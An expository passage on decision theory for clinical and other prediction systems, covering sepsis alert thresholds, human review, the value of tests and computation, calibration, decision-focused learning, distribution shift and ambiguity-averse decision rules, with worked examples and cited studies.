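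Comparing a model with those two simple policies can also rule it out even if it looks respectable. *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Van Claster and colleagues, 2023) describes two models for deciding which men with a raised blood marker should have a prostate biopsy. One had an AUC of 0.67 but was somewhat miscalibrated, and the other had an AUC of 0.61. Neither did better than giving every man a biopsy unless the risk threshold was above 30 percent, and few men would require a cancer risk that high before agreeing to a biopsy.

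Vickers and colleagues also argue against requiring a difference in net benefit to be statistically significant. In their hypothetical study of 600 men, using a model had a net benefit of 0.1674, and giving everyone a biopsy had a net benefit of 0.1574. The difference is equivalent to sparing nine in every 100 men a biopsy without missing more cancers, but it was not statistically significant. At a threshold of 7.5 percent, reaching significance would take about 12,000 men. But a doctor who sees a patient the next morning has to make a choice, and should choose the option with the higher expected utility on present evidence. This seems right if the calculation includes the cost of installing the model and training people to use it.

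### Human review as a third action

So far the program has had two actions, but it could also refer the patient to a doctor. Suppose that the doctor is always right and that a review adds a loss of 0.3 on the scale of the loss table, so the expected loss of review is 0.3 whatever the probability. Waiting has an expected loss of 9*p*, so review is better than waiting when *p* is above about 0.033. Treating has an expected loss of 1 − *p*, so review is better than treating when *p* is below 0.70. The program should therefore wait below 0.033, refer the patient to the doctor between 0.033 and 0.70, and treat without review above 0.70.

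The old threshold of 0.1 no longer separates any two actions. A hospital that calculates 0.1 from the cost of treatment and then uses it to decide when to page a doctor will page too rarely. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this confusion by distinguishing a system's score from the label used to page a nurse, and that label from the decision about care that follows. Each step has its own costs. A review that cost more than 0.9 would never be worthwhile, because the program's expected loss without a review is never more than 0.9.

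Real doctors make mistakes. Suppose that the reviewer misses 10 percent of sepsis cases and needlessly treats 5 percent of other patients. The expected loss of a review becomes

0.3 + 0.1 × 9*p* + 0.05 × (1 − *p*) = 0.35 + 0.85*p*

Review is now best only between about 0.043 and 0.35. The lower limit hardly moves, but the upper limit halves, because a reviewer who sees many real cases has many chances to dismiss one. Between 0.35 and 0.51, the review would still prevent some harm, but less than it costs. Above 0.51, following the reviewer's verdict causes more harm than treating everybody, even if the review is free. The hospital could avoid that by combining the verdict with the program's probability, but many workflows let the reviewer make the final decision. Where the law requires a person to confirm the decision, the hospital has more reason to measure how accurate its reviewers are.

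The doctors' error rates should come from the patients whom the program refers, who are likely to be harder to diagnose than average. The program and the doctor may also err on the same patients. If a laboratory reports a wrong value, both see it, so the doctor's agreement adds little evidence that the program is right. At worst, the doctor approves every recommendation, and the hospital pays 0.3 per patient for a review that changes no decisions.

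### What a test is worth

A blood test can be valued in the same way as a reviewer. An example is a test with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, used on 100 patients who each have a 0.2 probability of sepsis.

1. Of the 20 patients with sepsis, 18 test positive and 2 test negative.
2. Of the 80 without it, 16 test positive and 64 test negative.
3. Among the 34 positives, the probability of sepsis is 18/34, or 0.53, so the program treats them. The 16 needless treatments cost 16.
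4. Among the 66 negatives, the probability is 2/66, or 0.03, so the program waits. The 2 missed cases cost 18.

The total is 34, or 0.34 per patient. Without the test, the program would treat everybody, at an expected loss of 0.80. The difference, 0.46, is the test's *value of information*, and the hospital should order the test if it costs less than that. A perfect test would be worth 0.80. With the fallible reviewer, the expected loss for these patients would be 0.52, including the fee, so the test is the better choice if it costs less than 0.18.

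Information has value in a decision model only if it could change the action. At a probability of 0.02, a positive result from this test raises the probability only to 0.084, so the program waits whatever the result. Above about 0.47, the program treats even after a negative result. The test is worth nothing in either case. Its value peaks at 0.63 when the probability is at the threshold of 0.1. An engineer who orders tests for the patients whose diagnoses are most uncertain, those with probabilities nearest to 0.5, will spend money on tests that have little or no value.

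The value of a test depends partly on how quickly it returns a result. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that each hour's delay in treating sepsis is associated with a 4 percent increase in mortality, so a cheap test can be a poor choice if its result is slow.

Valuing tests one at a time can also undervalue them. For the patient at 0.02, two positive results with independent errors would raise the probability to 0.29, well above the threshold. Treating only after two positives is worth about 0.11 before subtracting the cost of the tests, even though the first test appears worthless on its own. Checking every possible sequence of tests soon becomes impractical, so programs often evaluate only the next test and sometimes stop too early as a result.

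The same reasoning applies to research. Vickers and colleagues recommend choosing the best option now, then asking whether more data could change that choice enough to justify collecting them. They add that people often call for further research to put off a decision, as happened with curbs on tobacco.

### What further computation is worth

A program can also improve its estimate by computing for longer, without new evidence about the patient. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, Eric Horvitz, and separately Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, treated computation as an action whose benefits must be weighed against the time it takes. Horvitz considered medical emergencies, where a patient may deteriorate while the computer works. Russell and Wefald studied search in games, where a program must decide whether to examine another line of play or make its move.

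Suppose that a quick model gives a patient a 0.12 probability of sepsis, and a slower model is equally likely to give 0.05 or 0.19. If the program acts on the quick estimate, it will treat the patient, with an expected loss of 0.88. If it runs the slower model first, it will wait at 0.05, with an expected loss of 0.45, or treat at 0.19, with an expected loss of 0.81. The average is 0.63, so running the slower model reduces the expected loss by 0.25, minus any harm from the delay. For another patient, the quick estimate is 0.6 and the slower model would give 0.5 or 0.7. The program would treat at either value, so it should treat immediately without running the slower model.

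Calculating the value of a computation is itself a computation, so a program that had to evaluate every computation before running it would never act. Russell and Wefald used estimates that take little computation, and valued each computation as if the program would act immediately afterwards. This assumption has the same weakness as valuing tests one at a time.

### Tool calls by AI agents

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in steps, often by calling tools such as a search engine or by consulting other models. Each call takes time and money. Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that a separate controller should decide which calls to make. The controller keeps a probability for something that matters to the task, such as whether code will pass its tests, and makes another call only if the expected gain is worth that time and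 money. It can also stop, or refer the question to a person. The language models need not have consistent beliefs, because the controller treats their messages as evidence.

After a message *z* from agent *i*, the controller updates its probability *r* for each outcome *y*:

new *r*(*y*) ∝ old *r*(*y*) × P(*z* | *y*)^α

This is Bayes's theorem with an added exponent α, which the controller sets for each agent. P(*z* | *y*) is the probability that agent *i* sends message *z* if the outcome is *y*, which developers can estimate from earlier tasks. An α below 1 gives less weight to messages from an agent that is unreliable or repeats other agents.

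Suppose that code has a 0.5 chance of being sound, and that a checking agent is four times as likely to approve sound code as faulty code. With α = 1, which treats approvals as independent, one approval raises the probability of soundness to 0.8, and a second from the same model raises it to 0.94. Suppose also that releasing faulty code carries a loss of 10, and that a full test, which finds every fault, carries a loss of 1. At 0.94, releasing the code untested has an expected loss of about 0.6, so the controller skips the test. But two approvals from one model are hardly independent, since the model may miss the same bug both times. With α = 0.5, the two approvals together raise the probability only to 0.8. Releasing the code untested then has an expected loss of 2, so the controller runs the test.

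Papamarkou and colleagues also apply the scheme to diagnosing a computer outage, which could be caused by a memory leak, a timing fault between parallel processes or a change in another company's software. Agents read the logs and recent code changes, and the controller calls in a human operator if the cause remains too uncertain. Relying on uncertainty alone can lead to unnecessary calls, because the first two causes don't need to be told apart if restarting the server would fix both equally well. The proposal's more general rule avoids such calls by comparing expected utilities.

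The main objection to the controller is that agents already work without it. Papamarkou and colleagues accept that ordinary prompting does well on short, low-stakes tasks, and that there is little evidence that agents perform worse without explicit probabilities. They expect the controller to matter more as tasks get longer and mistakes become more serious. They offer their examples as starting points rather than finished algorithms, so the argument for the controller is still mainly theoretical. The controller also depends on good estimates of how reliable each source is, including human reviewers, and agents tend to overstate their own chances of success. The proposal looks most promising for work such as coding, where developers can check outcomes and correct those estimates.

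### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, which supplies software to 56 percent of US hospitals and health systems, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and produces an alert when the score is above a cut-off chosen by the hospital. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

In 2021 Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital, where its AUC was 0.63. At a cut-off of 6, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67 percent, while flagging 18 percent of all stays. Only 12 percent of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have to assess eight patients to find one case. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Singh attributed the lower accuracy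 to Epic's definition of sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and had dated onset to when a clinician intervened, so the model learned to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, reported that Epic disputed the study. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but he thought its definition had little clinical use.

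The loss table allows a rough check on whether those alerts were worthwhile. If the hospital treated every flagged patient and would otherwise have treated nobody, the alerts would slightly reduce the expected loss, because 12 percent is just above the threshold of 10 percent. But doctors were already treating most of these patients. Of the 6,971 stays the model flagged, only 183 involved sepsis patients who had not received timely antibiotics. Even if the alerts had averted the full loss of 9 for all 183, the gain would be about 0.24 per flagged stay, so a review that added a loss of 0.3 would outweigh it.

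Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and it outperformed the first version at every site. As of August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

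The sepsis scores cannot go directly into the threshold formula, because a score of 60 does not mean a 60 percent risk. In the study by Wong and colleagues, one site needed a cut-off of 14 to catch 60 percent of cases and another needed 37, so a hospital that copies another's cut-off may get a very different trade-off between missed cases and false alarms. Measured performance also depends on the definition of sepsis. For the same model and patients, Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.85 under one standard definition and 0.94 under another.

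### When alerts compete for attention

Wong and colleagues also found that, at the cut-offs that caught 60 percent of cases, staff would have to deal with between 21 and 35 alerts for each one that sepsis followed within 12 hours. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) show how the usual method of evaluation understates this burden. They ran the second version, without local retraining, on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. Judged by the highest score in each stay, it had an AUC of 0.86 and gave six false alerts for every true one. When they judged each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. The results differ partly because patients without sepsis stayed for a median of under five hours, compared with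 almost seven days for those with it, so they had less time to set off a false alarm.

A loss table assigns the same loss to every false alert, however many others there have been that day. This would be reasonable if staff had unlimited time. Suppose they can check only ten patients a day, and unchecked patients get no treatment. With a high cut-off, the alarm flags ten patients who each have a 0.3 probability of sepsis, and staff find three cases on average. A lower cut-off adds twenty patients at 0.1, which is above the 0.033 limit calculated earlier for a faultless reviewer, so each would be worth checking. But staff can still check only ten, and if all the alerts look alike, they now find an average of about 1.7 cases a day instead of three.

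The calculation fails because it counts only the 0.3 for the reviewer's time and ignores the other checks that a check can displace. Checking a patient at 0.1 prevents an expected loss of 0.9, for a gain of 0.6. If that check displaces one on a patient at 0.3, the hospital forgoes a gain of 2.4. Flores and colleagues therefore distinguish between decisions that a system can make independently and those that share a fixed quota. With a quota of ten, staff should check the ten patients with the highest probabilities, and ranking measures such as the AUC become more relevant. But alerts arrive throughout the day, and a nurse choosing whom to check at noon can't know which alerts will come later.

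Hospitals can estimate the effect of such limits before they switch a system on. In *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023) calculate how much of a model's net benefit remains when resources run short. In one case, a hypothetical model recommends patients for intensive care, but only three beds are available. Converting surgical beds for the patients at highest risk recovers some of the lost benefit, but it also increases the loss from each false positive and changes the best rule for allocating beds.

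Many hospitals respond to excess alerts by muting further alerts for a few hours after each one. Wong and colleagues found that an eight-hour mute greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were still false. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated a mute of the same length, the AUC for individual predictions fell from 0.62 to 0.53, little better than guessing. They suggest this is probably because patients who later develop sepsis often set off a false alert early in their stay, which mutes further alerts as the real onset approaches. An early false alert can therefore lead staff to make an unnecessary check and then miss the sepsis a few hours later.

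## Getting probabilities good enough to act on

Every threshold in the sepsis example takes the program's probabilities at face value. If only 4 percent of the patients with an estimate of 0.12 have sepsis, the program will treat them all, although waiting would do less harm. A predictor *p* is *calibrated* if, for every value *v* that it reports,

P(sepsis | *p*(*x*) = *v*) = *v*

where *x* is the patient's record. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, explain what this gives someone who knows nothing about a case except the forecast. If the forecasts are calibrated, no rule for turning them into actions has a lower expected loss than treating them as true probabilities, whatever the loss table. If they are not, there is some loss table under which taking them at face value does unnecessary harm. One calibrated model can therefore serve two hospitals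 that disagree about how bad a missed case is.

Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. In a hospital where 5 percent of patients have sepsis, a program that reports 0.05 for everyone is perfectly calibrated, but it waits in every case, at an average loss of 0.45. Suppose a second program reports 0.32 for a tenth of the patients and 0.02 for the rest, and both figures are right. It is also calibrated, but it treats the first group, which lowers the average loss to 0.23.

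Probabilities can also be calibrated overall because their errors cancel out. Suppose a program reports a probability of 0.12 for a group of patients. A fifth of them take drugs that weaken the immune system, and their true probability is 0.28, while the true probability for the others is 0.08. The average is 0.12, so the reported probability is calibrated, but the program treats everyone when four in five should wait. *Multicalibration* requires calibration within each of many groups. Someone still has to choose the groups, and the choice depends on how much data there is.

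### When a wrong probability costs something

Suppose a patient's true probability of sepsis is 0.2. If the program reports 0.05, it waits, which adds 1.0 to the expected loss. If it reports 0.5, it treats the patient, as it should. That error adds nothing, although 0.5 is twice as far from the truth. In general, for a true probability *p*,

added loss = 10 × |*p* − 0.1| if the threshold lies between the report and *p*, and 0 otherwise

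The added loss depends on how far the true probability is from the threshold, not on the size of the error. For the patient at 0.2, a report of 0.09 adds as much loss as a report of 0. For a patient at 0.11, any report below the threshold adds only 0.1, because the two actions are almost equally good.

Human review changes which errors matter. With the faultless reviewer described earlier, the program refers everyone with a reported probability between 0.033 and 0.70 to a doctor, so reporting 0.05 for the patient whose probability is 0.2 does no harm. Reporting 0.8 now adds 0.5 to the expected loss, because the program treats the patient without the review that would have reduced the expected loss to 0.3.

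The most popular measure of miscalibration, the *expected calibration error*, is the average gap between the reported probabilities and the actual frequencies. It doesn't account for the thresholds at which decisions change. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, proposed instead measuring the largest expected loss a decision-maker could suffer by trusting the forecasts, over all decision problems with utilities between 0 and 1.

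The two measures can differ widely. Gopalan and Hu compare two forecasters, each with an expected calibration error of, say, 0.05. The first always reports 0.5 for an event that happens 55 percent of the time. Someone whose threshold for acting lies between 0.5 and 0.55 makes the wrong choice every time and can lose up to 0.1 per decision. The second forecaster's reports cover the whole range evenly, and each is 0.05 too high. For any one threshold, only the few reports just above it lead to the wrong choice, and the largest possible loss is below 0.003.

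### Calibration where decisions need it

Full calibration becomes impractical when there are many possible outcomes. A model that gives probabilities for seven skin conditions, rounded to the nearest tenth, can produce 8,008 different forecasts. Checking its calibration means comparing each forecast with the conditions that patients who received it actually had, and most forecasts will have few patients or none.

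Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, proposed a weaker requirement, *decision calibration*. It starts from a set of loss functions, such as all those with three possible actions. For each loss function, and each decision rule that is optimal under some loss function in the set, the average loss calculated from the forecasts must equal the average loss that actually occurs. This has two benefits:

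- A decision-maker whose losses are in the set can't do better by switching to a rule designed for other losses in the set.
- The decision-maker knows the average loss in advance. A hospital that reports 0.5 for patients at 0.2 makes the right decision but expects 50 needless treatments per 100 patients and gets 80.

Zhao and colleagues also give a way to correct an existing model. Suppose the program treats 200 patients with an average forecast of 0.3, and 80 of them turn out to have sepsis. The forecasts for that group are 0.1 too low on average, so the procedure adds 0.1 to each. It then finds the decision rule with the largest remaining gap, corrects the forecasts again, and repeats this until every gap is within a chosen tolerance. The amount of data it needs grows with the number of actions and outcomes, but not with the number of different forecasts.

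One test used a neural network that classified skin lesions with about 90 percent accuracy. Before the forecasts were corrected, a hospital using them to decide whether to treat would usually have suffered a much larger loss than they implied. After correction, the actual and forecast losses nearly matched. About five rounds of correction were enough across 500 randomly generated loss functions. The decisions themselves improved only slightly, so the main gain was knowing how much harm to expect. The guarantee covers only averages, so a hospital can't promise any particular patient a low expected loss.

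### Training a predictor on its decisions

Developers usually train a predictor to minimise a general measure of error, such as the average squared error, and then use its output to make decisions. All predictors make some errors, and this kind of training takes no account of which ones would change a decision. *Decision-focused learning* trains the predictor on the regret of the decisions that follow from it. Let *c* be the true costs, *ĉ* the predicted costs, and *w*(*ĉ*) the plan that would be cheapest if the predictions were right. The loss for one case is

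regret = (true cost of *w*(*ĉ*)) − (true cost of *w*(*c*))

Suppose an ambulance can take one of two routes, and two predictors estimate the journey times in minutes.

| | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route chosen | Minutes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True time | 10 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Predictor A | 11.5 | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| Predictor B | 20 | 30 | 1 | 0 |

Predictor B has a total squared error of 424, compared with 3.25 for Predictor A, but its predictions lead to the faster route. *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (Elmachtoub and Grigas, 2017) gives a similar example, in which a single measurement is used to predict the costs of two roads. Two straight lines that closely fit the costs cross in the wrong place, so using them often leads to the wrong road. Another pair fits the costs very poorly but crosses in the right place, and using it leads to the right road every time in the training data.

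Regret is hard to train on directly because training usually makes small changes to a model to reduce its loss, and a small change in the predictions usually leaves the chosen route, and so the regret, unchanged. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore use a substitute called SPO+, which is never smaller than the regret and changes gradually with the predictions. In the ambulance example, SPO+ is zero if the predicted advantage of the faster route is at least half its true advantage, and rises steadily as the prediction falls further below that level. *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) still uses SPO+ as its main training loss, but proposes minimising the average regret over the worst cases, such as the worst tenth, instead of over all cases.

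Wilder, Dilkina and Tambe (2018), in *Melding the Data-Decisions Pipeline*, extended the approach to problems such as choosing a set of items. Their method allows fractions of an item during training, so that the choice can change gradually, and rounds to whole items afterwards. In one experiment, a neural network predicted how likely each of 100 advertising channels was to reach each of 500 customers, and a program then chose ten channels. The chosen channels reached about 46 customers when they trained the network on squared error, and about 73 when they trained it on the quality of the resulting choices. The second training method produced a squared error 17 times as large, because the predictions were far too high for most channels, but they still showed which channels were better than others.

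A random forest, a more flexible model trained only for accuracy, did about as well, reaching 72 customers. A harder task was to pair scientific papers that cite each other, and the available data were too weak to predict the citations accurately. The random forest averaged 3.7 correct pairs on this task, while the best decision-trained network averaged 6.2.

More recent results also suggest that the method helps most when the model can't fit the data well. Lee, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error*, used a linear model to predict travel costs on a small road grid. When the true costs were only slightly non-linear, squared-error training gave a regret of 0.14 percent of the best possible cost and SPO+ gave 0.12 percent. When they were highly non-linear, the figures were 15.4 and 4.4 percent, and the paper's new method gave 4.2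 percent. *Decision-Focused Learning with Directional Gradients* (2024) notes that ordinary training usually does better when the model can represent the true relationship. A developer with plenty of data and a flexible model therefore has less reason to use decision-focused learning.

Training on regret can cause problems when the decision problem changes. Suppose roadworks add a known delay of four minutes to Route 1, making the true times 14 and 12. Predictor A's estimates become 15.5 and 11, which now lead to the correct choice. Predictor B's become 24 and 30, which lead to the slower route and lose two minutes. Training on regret did not keep B's predictions realistic, because doubling all of them would have left every choice the same. Similarly, a sepsis model trained only for decisions at a threshold of 0.1 might output 0.11 for every patient who should be treated and 0.09 for everyone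 else. If the hospital later decides that a missed case is 19 times as bad as a needless treatment, the threshold falls to 0.05 and the program treats everybody. With a calibrated model, the hospital would only have to change the threshold.

Lee and colleagues tested a related problem by changing the constraints after training while keeping the costs the same. When they swapped the start and destination on the road grid, existing decision-focused methods did much worse, and squared-error training held up best. Squared-error training also held up best in a portfolio problem when they allowed bets on falling prices. But when they reduced the capacity in a packing problem, decision-focused methods did better. For a hospital whose loss table is open to dispute, calibrated probabilities still seem the safer choice. Decision-focused learning suits problems such as delivery routing, if the costs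 and constraints are stable.

### When the cases change

A model that is calibrated on one group of patients may be miscalibrated on another. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases developers used to build a model and the cases it is applied to. Suppose the sepsis program moves to a ward where the odds of sepsis are twice as high at every score. A score of 0.08 then corresponds to a true probability of about 0.15. The program wrongly waits for every patient with a score between 0.053 and 0.1, even though it still ranks patients in the same order.

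*An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* (2026) measured such a failure in a model that predicts which thyroid cancers will resist radioactive iodine treatment. On patients from another location, the model had a very good AUC, close to 0.90, but only about 61 cases occurred for every 100 it predicted. Its *calibration slope*, which is 1 when predictions are spread out by the right amount, was 0.304, so the predictions were much too extreme. At that slope, predicted odds of 9 to 1 should be only about 2 to 1, before any correction to the overall level.

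A hospital can often correct such errors without changing the model itself. The usual method, *Platt scaling*, fits two numbers, *a* and *b*, to recent local cases:

corrected log-odds = *a* + *b* × original log-odds

Here *a* adjusts the overall level of risk, and *b* adjusts the spread. Sometimes adjusting *a* is enough. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* (2026) adjusted only *a* for a model of heart complications in Kawasaki disease, a childhood illness, because the complications affected 2.4 percent of patients in one city and 9.7 percent in another. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* (2026) found that 22 risk factors in a Polish intensive-care registry had become more or less strongly associated with death. These changes partly cancelled out, and the model's predictions mainly needed a correction to their overall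 level.

Platt scaling can't help a model rank patients more accurately, because it leaves their order unchanged as long as *b* is positive. If the new patients differ in ways that change the correct order, developers have to retrain the model.

### Monitoring and recalibration

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, studied how much regular recalibration helps over a decade. They used US veterans' records from 2013 to build models that predict death, readmission and pneumonia after surgery, following the design of a widely used risk calculator. They then tested the models on almost 1.6 million operations from 2014 to 2023. Software monitored each model's calibration and, when it worsened, chose the simplest adequate correction. It recalibrated the death model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times.

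This kept the death and pneumonia models' calibration stable but did not restore their accuracy. It restored both for the readmission model, although sensitivity fell below its original level. The accuracy figures are a poor measure of harm to patients, because Davis and colleagues set their cut-offs by the Youden index, which does not account for the losses.

The pneumonia model's accuracy fell faster for Black patients than for White patients. Recalibration improved accuracy for both groups but did not close the gap. It also improved calibration more for men, who made up 91 percent of the patients, than for women. A hospital that monitors only its overall figures could miss both differences.

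Monitoring calibration requires outcomes, which may arrive late or never. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models* (2025) therefore looked for changes in the inputs alone, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. It detected shifts with several causes, including changes in laboratory tests and in where patients were admitted from. Updating the model in response to detected shifts significantly improved its performance during the COVID-19 pandemic. Davis and colleagues cite a sepsis model already in use that was temporarily shut down because its alerts rose by 43 percent in the early months of the pandemic.

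But a change in the inputs doesn't always require a change in the decision. *Deciding When to Decide* (Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu, 2026) gives the example of a planner who divides a city into two police districts, balancing response times against officers' workloads. If calls increase evenly across the city, a standard test would report a shift, but the old boundary is still the best one. The boundary may need to change if calls move from one neighbourhood to another.

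The RADAR method estimates the regret of keeping the old plan. It first infers from that plan how the planner weighs response times against workloads. It then uses half of the recent data to find the best new plan, and the other half to estimate how much worse the old plan is. It raises an alarm only if the difference is clearly above a tolerance set in advance. In tests on simulated problems and police districts, RADAR distinguished harmful shifts from harmless ones more reliably than methods that use only the data. However, it assumes the old plan was the best one when the planner adopted it. If the planner made a mistake, RADAR treats the mistake as a preference and judges new plans by it.

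## Choosing when the probabilities are unknown

When outcomes go unrecorded, the data may narrow a probability to a range without giving any reason to pick one number within it. Decision theorists call this kind of uncertainty *ambiguity*.

### Ellsberg's urn

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that many reasonable people treat ambiguity differently from ordinary risk. In the best-known example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Someone draws one ball, and four bets pay these amounts in dollars.

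| | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| C | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| D | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The most common answers were A over B and D over C. The first choice suggests that red is more likely than black, and the second suggests the opposite, so no probabilities fit both and the pair violates Savage's axioms. Savage himself made these choices when Ellsberg asked him the questions. Allais had stated every probability in his questions, but Ellsberg left some unknown, and people seem to avoid bets whose odds they don't know.

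Ellsberg proposed a rule that produces these answers. It scores an action by a weighted average of its expected utility under the best single estimate of the probabilities and its lowest expected utility under any probabilities the evidence allows. The weight on the first reflects confidence in the estimate.

Howard Raiffa used a coin toss to argue against preferring A to B and D to C. Suppose a player gets bet A on heads and bet D on tails. Whatever the colour of the ball, the player has a half chance of winning $100. The same is true if the player gets B on heads and C on tails, so the two packages are equivalent. Yet someone with those preferences ought to prefer the first package. Ellsberg answered that adding the coin changes the problem.

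### Outcomes that nobody sees

A lender creates ambiguity by doing its job. Suppose it approves 60 percent of applicants, and 10 percent of those default. That makes 6 defaults per 100 applicants. Nobody knows what the 40 rejected applicants would have done, so the default rate among all applicants could be anywhere from 6 to 46 percent. In general,

lowest rate = (rate among observed cases) × (share observed)

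highest rate = lowest rate + (share unobserved)

The range is as wide as the share of missing outcomes, and more applications handled in the same way would not narrow it. Computer scientists call this the *selective labels* problem. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) gives two other examples. Courts learn whether defendants miss their hearings only if a judge releases them, and hospitals learn whether patients had a heart attack only if a doctor orders the test.

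The usual remedy is to assume that outcomes are *missing at random*, so that rejected applicants would default as often as approved applicants with similar records. The statistician Donald Rubin argued that this assumption becomes more believable as the records become more detailed. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, reply that there is no general reason to expect this, and that adding a detail can make a correct assumption false. A doctor may order a test because of how a patient looks, which the record doesn't include. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) provides direct evidence against the assumption in lending, having found that rejected applicants had higher default rates on their other credit.

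Weaker assumptions can still narrow the range. If rejected applicants would default one to three times as often as approved ones, the overall default rate is between 10 and 18 percent. Comparing decision-makers also helps. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, imagines three clinicians whose records put the survival rate under a treatment between 0.4 and 0.7, between 0.2 and 0.6, and between 0.5 and 1. If their patients would respond equally well, the rate must lie in all three ranges, and so between 0.5 and 0.6, a result that would be the same without the first range, even though it is the narrowest.

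Rambachan and colleagues applied such limits to personal loan applications at a large Australian bank. Changing the assumption about rejected applicants considerably changed who counted as a high or low risk. The bank's benchmark score also appeared more accurate for people with higher incomes in an analysis that ignored the problem. The researchers calculated how different the unseen cases would have to be for that gap to vanish, which gives the bank a specific claim to investigate.

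Without any assumptions, data may barely narrow the range of possible probabilities. In a May 2024 poll, 54.4 percent of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4 percent of the people contacted had responded. Assuming nothing about the non-respondents, Dominitz and Manski put support in the whole population between 0.7 and 99.4 percent. They suggest narrowing this range by using follow-up studies and election results to limit how far non-respondents could differ from respondents.

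Dominitz and Manski also doubt that current AI systems will handle missing data better than people do, because machine learning researchers mostly fill the gaps by assuming that data are missing at random. They report finding no machine learning work that accepts a range of possible values instead, but Rambachan and colleagues use machine learning to estimate such ranges, so the forecast is not very convincing.

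### Three rules for the sepsis alarm

Suppose doctors test 90 of every 100 patients with a certain score and find sepsis in 2. The other 10 go home untested, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.12, a range that includes the treatment threshold of 0.1.

| | Expected loss at 0.02 | Expected loss at 0.12 | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
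| Wait | 0.18 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 0.20 |

*Maximin* picks the action whose worst result is least bad. Here that is treating, with a worst-case loss of 0.98 against 1.08 for waiting. *Minimax regret* picks the action whose largest possible shortfall from the best action is smallest. That is waiting, with a largest shortfall of 0.20 against 0.80 for treating. Expected utility needs a *prior*, a probability for each possible rate, but the choice here depends only on the average rate under that prior. If every rate is equally likely, the average is 0.07 and the program waits. Under Ellsberg's rule, with 0.07 as the estimate, the program treats only if the weight on that estimate is below a quarter.

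Maximin guarantees that the hospital's expected loss from treating will not exceed 0.98, whatever the true rate. This guarantee is useful when the worst case would be ruinous or when an opponent can bring it about. But *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021) repeats a common criticism that the rule is unreasonably pessimistic. In the sepsis case, maximin lowers the worst-case expected loss by 0.10 but raises the expected loss by 0.80 if the rate is low.

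Maximin can also depend on harm that neither action affects. Suppose patients without sepsis have some other illness that this treatment doesn't help, and the hospital adds a loss of 2 for each of them to its table of avoidable harm. The worst loss becomes 2.94 for treating and 2.84 for waiting, so the maximin choice changes from treating to waiting. The regrets are unchanged, because the added loss is the same for both actions.

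Minimax regret avoids that problem and counts both kinds of error, needless treatment and missed cases, but its ranking of two actions can depend on whether a third is available. For example, a new drug might be much better for sepsis patients than the existing treatment but harsher on everyone else, with an expected loss of 1.10 at the low rate and 0.20 at the high rate. Adding the drug as an option makes the worst regret 0.80 for the existing treatment, 0.88 for waiting and 0.92 for the drug, so the hospital would switch from waiting to the existing treatment even though it doesn't use the drug.

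Expected utility has neither flaw, and it can use whatever the staff know. Dominitz and Manski object that there is often little credible basis for choosing a prior. Their objection is fair for many problems, but a rough prior is enough for this one. The average rate exceeds 0.1 only if more than eight of the ten untested patients are expected to have sepsis, and doctors presumably skip the test mainly for patients who look well. The same knowledge helps a hospital that refuses to use a prior. If at most half of the untested patients have sepsis, the rate can't exceed 0.07, so waiting is better throughout the range and all the rules lead to that choice.

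The rules would also agree if human review added little loss. With the faultless reviewer described earlier, referring the patient has an expected loss of 0.3 whatever the rate, and its worst regret is 0.12. Referral is then the best choice under maximin, minimax regret, and expected utility with an average rate of 0.07.

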